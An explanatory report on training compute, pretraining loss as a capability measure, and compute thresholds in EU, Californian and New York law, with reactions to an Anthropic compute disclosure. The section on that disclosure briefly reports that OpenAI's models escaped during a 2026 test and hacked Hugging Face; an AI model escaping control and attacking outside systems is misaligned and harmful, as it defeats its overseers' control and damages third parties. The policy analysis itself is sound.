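| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 48 |
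| Research papers | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.383 | 45 |
| Reasoning on mathematics problems | 0.678 | 0.647 | 0.587 | 127 |

Magic says it can match DeepSeek's model with about 50 times fewer FLOPs, or around half of GPT-3's training compute. That implies DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic's largest model used about a fifth of that and had a lower loss than DeepSeek's on all three kinds of text, so Magic's advantage doesn't depend on the fitted curve. The compute multiplier varies with the kind of text. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was 47 on code but only 15 on mathematics.

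All three tests measure how well the models predict text, not whether they can fix a program, answer questions or carry out a long task, or how much they would gain from post-training. The tests also don't cover everyday prose or general knowledge. The problem that led Patel and Han to avoid using loss may also apply here, since Magic may have used a larger share of code, papers and mathematics than DeepSeek did. A 50-fold saving on these tests is strong evidence that the recipe is an efficient way to train models to predict technical text, but the saving on other abilities could be much smaller.

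In Magic's smaller runs, loss on private code fell by 18% as compute grew about a hundredfold. OpenAI's loss on its own code fell by 16% between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI needed a very large increase in compute, a much better training recipe, or some of both. The comparison is good only to an order of magnitude, because the two companies used different code and different units, and gains usually shrink as models grow.

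### Loss compared with a FLOP count

Loss is a better guide than compute to what a base model can do, because it reflects how well the developer divided the compute between model size and amount of text, and how well they chose the text. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia (2022) found that loss predicted models' behaviour better than their size or training compute. Du (2024) tested models on 12 datasets and found that loss predicted their scores regardless of their size or how much text they had processed.

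Kaplan similarly argues that total training compute is a far worse indicator of current models' capability than loss, because better algorithms have contributed so much to progress. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models were each trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The choice of test text weakens this advantage, though perhaps only slightly. Critics of OpenAI's chart, including the philosopher Toby Ord, object that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general progress. Ivanov checked this by measuring loss separately on web text, code and a mixture of other sources. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice of text hardly changed the main result. This suggests that a reasonably broad test text would be good enough to compare large general models.

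Loss also doesn't indicate which abilities a model has. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further major capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. But OpenAI could link the mathematical results to a loss value only after training the model, and Pachocki lists the weak connection between loss and practical tests as one of the proposal's problems. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, either.

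Loss would become less reliable if companies had a reason to make it look worse. A company facing a limit could lower the learning rate less at the end of pretraining, report a higher loss, and make up the difference during later training. It could also train partly on an objective other than predicting the next token, or format the test text differently from the training text. Kaplan argues that these changes would cost a company almost nothing, because pretraining loss doesn't matter to customers, whereas making a finished model score worse usually means selling a worse product.

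*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be very capable, yet its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick, but an unusual tokenizer or a new training objective might have a legitimate purpose, so manipulation is hard to define. A limit on pretraining perplexity would also encourage companies to use smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, or to move ordinary next-token training into the reinforcement learning stage, where the pretraining loss wouldn't measure it.

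For now, outsiders can't rank companies by loss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 were measured on different texts and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the leading companies. Different tokenizers wouldn't be an obstacle if loss were measured in bits per byte.

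A shared test would still not measure post-training, so developers would also need to report how they divide their compute. Anthropic has begun to publish some of these figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes compute allocation among its three measures. To explain the difference in capability between models such as GPT-4o and o3, a company would have to report the compute used for pretraining and for reinforcement learning separately for each model.

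## What a compute figure can support in forecasts and in law

Developers rarely report the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, so forecasters and regulators usually have to work from a single FLOP total for each model, often an outsider's estimate.

### Inferences from a single total

A FLOP total is most reliable as a measure of the resources behind a model. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a developer reaches 40% of that speed and pays $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 chips for three months and costs $140 million. The same calculation can estimate compute from cost. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). On the same assumptions, $20 million to $50 million pays for 1.4 to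 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A total also ranks models well within one family, where compute explained over 90% of the variation in Ruan and colleagues' general score. Between recipes from the same period, the ranking is less certain. If each recipe's efficiency varies independently along a bell curve, with the 41-fold gap that Mertens and colleagues found between efficient and inefficient models, the model with more compute has the following chance of being the better one:

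| Ratio of compute | Chance that the model with more compute is better |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 57% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 10 | 87% |
| 100 | 99% |

The true odds are probably closer to even, because the 41-fold figure leaves out average differences between developers.

Comparing training compute across years requires a correction for improvements in training recipes. If recipes become six times as efficient each year, these improvements offset a tenfold lead in compute in 1.3 years. If they become 2.7 times as efficient each year, this takes 2.3 years. Over three years, the two rates give corrections that differ by a factor of about eleven.

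The riskiest use of a training compute total is to rule out a capability. Anyone who had taken StarCoder's total as the minimum for writing short Python functions would have been wrong by a factor of 220 when phi-1 appeared. A low total does support the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown the ability with so little compute, but a better training recipe can make that claim out of date.

### A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP

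If a forecaster knows only that a language model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the sixteen released models compared earlier give a rough idea of what to expect. Fifteen of them have MMLU scores. All sixteen used less compute, between 30% and 86% of that amount, so their scores slightly understate what to expect from this model. As the forecaster learns more about the model, fewer of the sixteen remain good comparisons.

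| What the forecaster knows | Comparable models | Range of MMLU scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP only | 15 | 34% to 85% |
| The developer released it in 2024 or 2025 | 8 | 63% to 85% |
| It had 300 to 3,000 tokens per parameter | 4 | 67% to 85% |
| Its text was rich in mathematics and exercises | 3 | 74% to 85% |
| A frontier model wrote a large share of the text | 2 | 78% to 85% |

The two remaining models, Phi-3-medium and Phi-4, were both scored after post-training. If post-training adds 4 to 11 points, as suggested earlier, base models of this kind would score between 67% and 81%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the model has had post-training should allow for a score between 67% and 85%. If the forecaster learns that it has, the range narrows to between 78% and 85%.

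Two models from one company are too few for a confident forecast. The whole group also leaves out unreleased models that turned out badly, so the true range of capability extends lower.

The date narrows the range most in this example. A forecaster who ignores it and bases the estimate on older models will underestimate a new one.

Ignoring the split between parameters and tokens has the opposite effect, because the usual assumption is a compute-optimal split, which is the most favourable one. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the best use of 10²⁴ FLOP is a model with 96 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. A model trained with the same compute at one token per parameter would be only as good as a compute-optimal one trained with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The equivalent is 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 1,000 tokens per parameter and 3 × 10²² FLOP at 20,000, a thirty-third of the compute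 used. The MMLU table shows little of this effect because the models also differ in training text and architecture.

An estimate of capability from compute that leaves out the data recipe can be too high or too low, depending on the test. Phi-4 did much better on exams than its compute suggested but recalled few obscure facts. Leaving out a teacher model makes the estimate for its student too low, and anyone who then sees the student's score will think the recipe is more efficient than it is. Leaving out post-training, or the compute a model uses while answering, also makes the estimate too low, particularly in mathematics and programming.

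### Compute thresholds in law

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that the order inspired the high thresholds in later American bills. European thresholds are lower.

| Rule | Threshold | Compute that counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
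| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, from the Commission's guidelines | Training, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic text | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | The same | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Close to California's definition | Takes effect in January 2027 |

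Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

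In California, the threshold determines which models and companies the law covers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which a California State Assembly analysis describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) states that the compute total includes reinforcement learning.

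New York's legislature passed a different definition in 2025. It would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, however few FLOPs that was. This was an unusual attempt to account for the teacher model's contribution, since the EU and California rules don't count the teacher's training towards the student's total. Amendments agreed when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act brought it closer to California's law and added a similar $500 million revenue test. Illinois has since enacted frontier legislation too, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. Other legislators have proposed thresholds based on cost instead of compute. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill for companies that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on any one model.

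These choices can affect how the law classifies some of the models discussed earlier. GPT-3 would count as general-purpose in the EU, with about three times the compute required. Llama 3 405B is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but below California's. DeepSeek V4 Pro took nearly 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain, judging by Magic's comparison, so whether its total reaches 10²⁵ depends on how much compute DeepSeek used for post-training and synthetic text. Trinity Large is well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, but mistakenly counting its inactive parameters would put it at four times the threshold.

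### Hooker's objections and the case for a first filter

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so any fixed number is partly a guess. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. In July 2024, no model in use was above the American threshold, and known harms such as toxic text and leaked training data had occurred in much smaller models.

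Hooker also says that better data, better training methods and extra compute used when a model answers keep changing how much capability a FLOP yields. Hooker cites small models that beat much larger ones on Hugging Face's leaderboard, such as Llama 3 8B against Falcon 180B. That example exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds because it compares model size rather than compute. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on 15 trillion, so by 6ND Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Aya 23 8B, another example, beat BLOOM with 4.5% of its parameters. A model of Aya's size would match BLOOM's training compute with about 8 trillion tokens, just over half of what Llama 3 8B had.

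Even a fivefold reversal, in which a model outperforms one trained with five times its compute, is a problem for a law that treats every model above a compute threshold as riskier than every model below it. Hooker adds that vague rules for counting compute invite manipulation. The EU's guidelines have since closed some of these gaps by listing what counts toward the total, but a developer can still spend compute on longer answers instead of more training.

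Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a more limited use in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect measure of risk and shouldn't determine safeguards by itself. But capability generally rises with compute, developers can estimate compute before training, and outsiders can check it more easily than most alternatives. They would use a threshold to choose which models to examine, then decide on safeguards from tests and risk assessments. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then only have to submit a notification and do some testing.

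A dangerous model below the threshold is a harder case for this view. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which Heim wrote with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, considers small, efficient models. It argues that a better training recipe gives more developers access to an existing ability, but also lets the developer with the most compute build a more capable model. New dangerous abilities should therefore appear first in the largest training runs, and governments would have time to study them before smaller developers caught up.

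How much time they would have depends on how fast recipes improve. At the two yearly rates given above, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after 1.3 to 2.3 years. The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. At the same rates, a developer three years later could match a 2023 model trained with that much compute using between 5 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a serious failure if the aim is to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, but not if the aim is to examine the newest abilities. The argument also assumes that the models with the newest abilities used the most compute, which looked less certain in December 2026.

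### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people overestimate how much compute the company uses. He said that most Claude models released that year, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. On LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays his clarification that the figure includes post-training, which makes it directly comparable with SB 53's threshold. The disclosure surprised people because Anthropic had told Mollick in early 2025 that future models would be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as Willison records.

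According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by the Chinese outlet IT之家, McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the pace of progress at the frontier less closely than people expected, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. McCandlish also concluded that capability could improve faster even if training runs don't grow much, because AI is taking over more of the research into algorithms. McCandlish still considers compute essential to AI research, but wants policy to take account of what models can do and how much they speed up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

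McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could by itself miss capable models, and that it had already left one serious incident outside the rules. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the lack of coverage a mistake. The compute threshold may not be the only reason the hack wasn't covered, because SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured.

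Anthropic had described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but in June 2026 it proposed a threshold of 10²⁵. Its policy framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers that train models with more than that amount of compute and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's, but the revenue and spending test would exempt a small company however much compute it used. Anthropic expects the FLOP needed for a dangerous model to fall, and says a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

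McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two figures. This counts in the proposal's favour, since Anthropic is asking for rules that would cover more of its own models. But the disclosure also promotes Anthropic as efficient, and outsiders can't check the claim. McCandlish also didn't say which models were below 10²⁶ FLOP. If the strongest ones were above it, the disclosure is weaker evidence against that threshold than it first seems.

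### Reactions to the disclosure

Some early reactions were about international agreements more than state law. backslashN called the news very bad for plans that rely on verifying compute. In one such plan, called Plan A, countries would monitor every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, which would make it safe to publish better algorithms. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners assumed, clusters too small to be monitored could soon be able to train them. Another user replied that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

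Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, disagreed in the same discussion. A claim about "most" Claude models still allows the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to be above 10²⁶ FLOP. In his example, the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and improvements made in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of three, so matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, and even if they are right, a further threefold saving would take only 7 to 13 months at the yearly rates used above. Nesov's reply therefore suggests that compute monitoring could still work for now if someone keeps lowering the threshold.

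Nesov also suspects that one of the smaller Claude models, Opus 4.8, may have learned from a larger one. If so, its compute total leaves out the much larger amount used to train its teacher, as phi-1's total did. Training the teacher would still have required a monitored cluster, but a group that stole or copied such a model could build on it with far less compute.

The disclosure also showed how uncertain outside estimates are. Nesov had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and after it he considered a figure four times lower. Part of the uncertainty comes from numerical precision, because a chip can perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and an estimate based on hardware and running time depends on which the developer used. California's threshold counts each operation equally, whatever its precision.

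California will have to consider some of these questions soon, because *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires its Department of Technology to recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. According to the findings in *California SB 53* (2025), models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

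The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists criteria for the review. A developer should be able to tell before training whether the law will apply, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. The first two criteria favour compute over capability tests and pretraining loss, because nobody knows a model's scores or final loss in advance. Compute is harder to verify while developers keep their totals secret. Hooker suggests a threshold that moves each year to cover a fixed percentage of the models released, but this would fail the first criterion because a developer would need to know what its competitors were about to release. Hooker also suggests an index combining several measures, which would be harder to keep simple.

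California may also rely less on compute. Recommendations released on 18 November propose baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).
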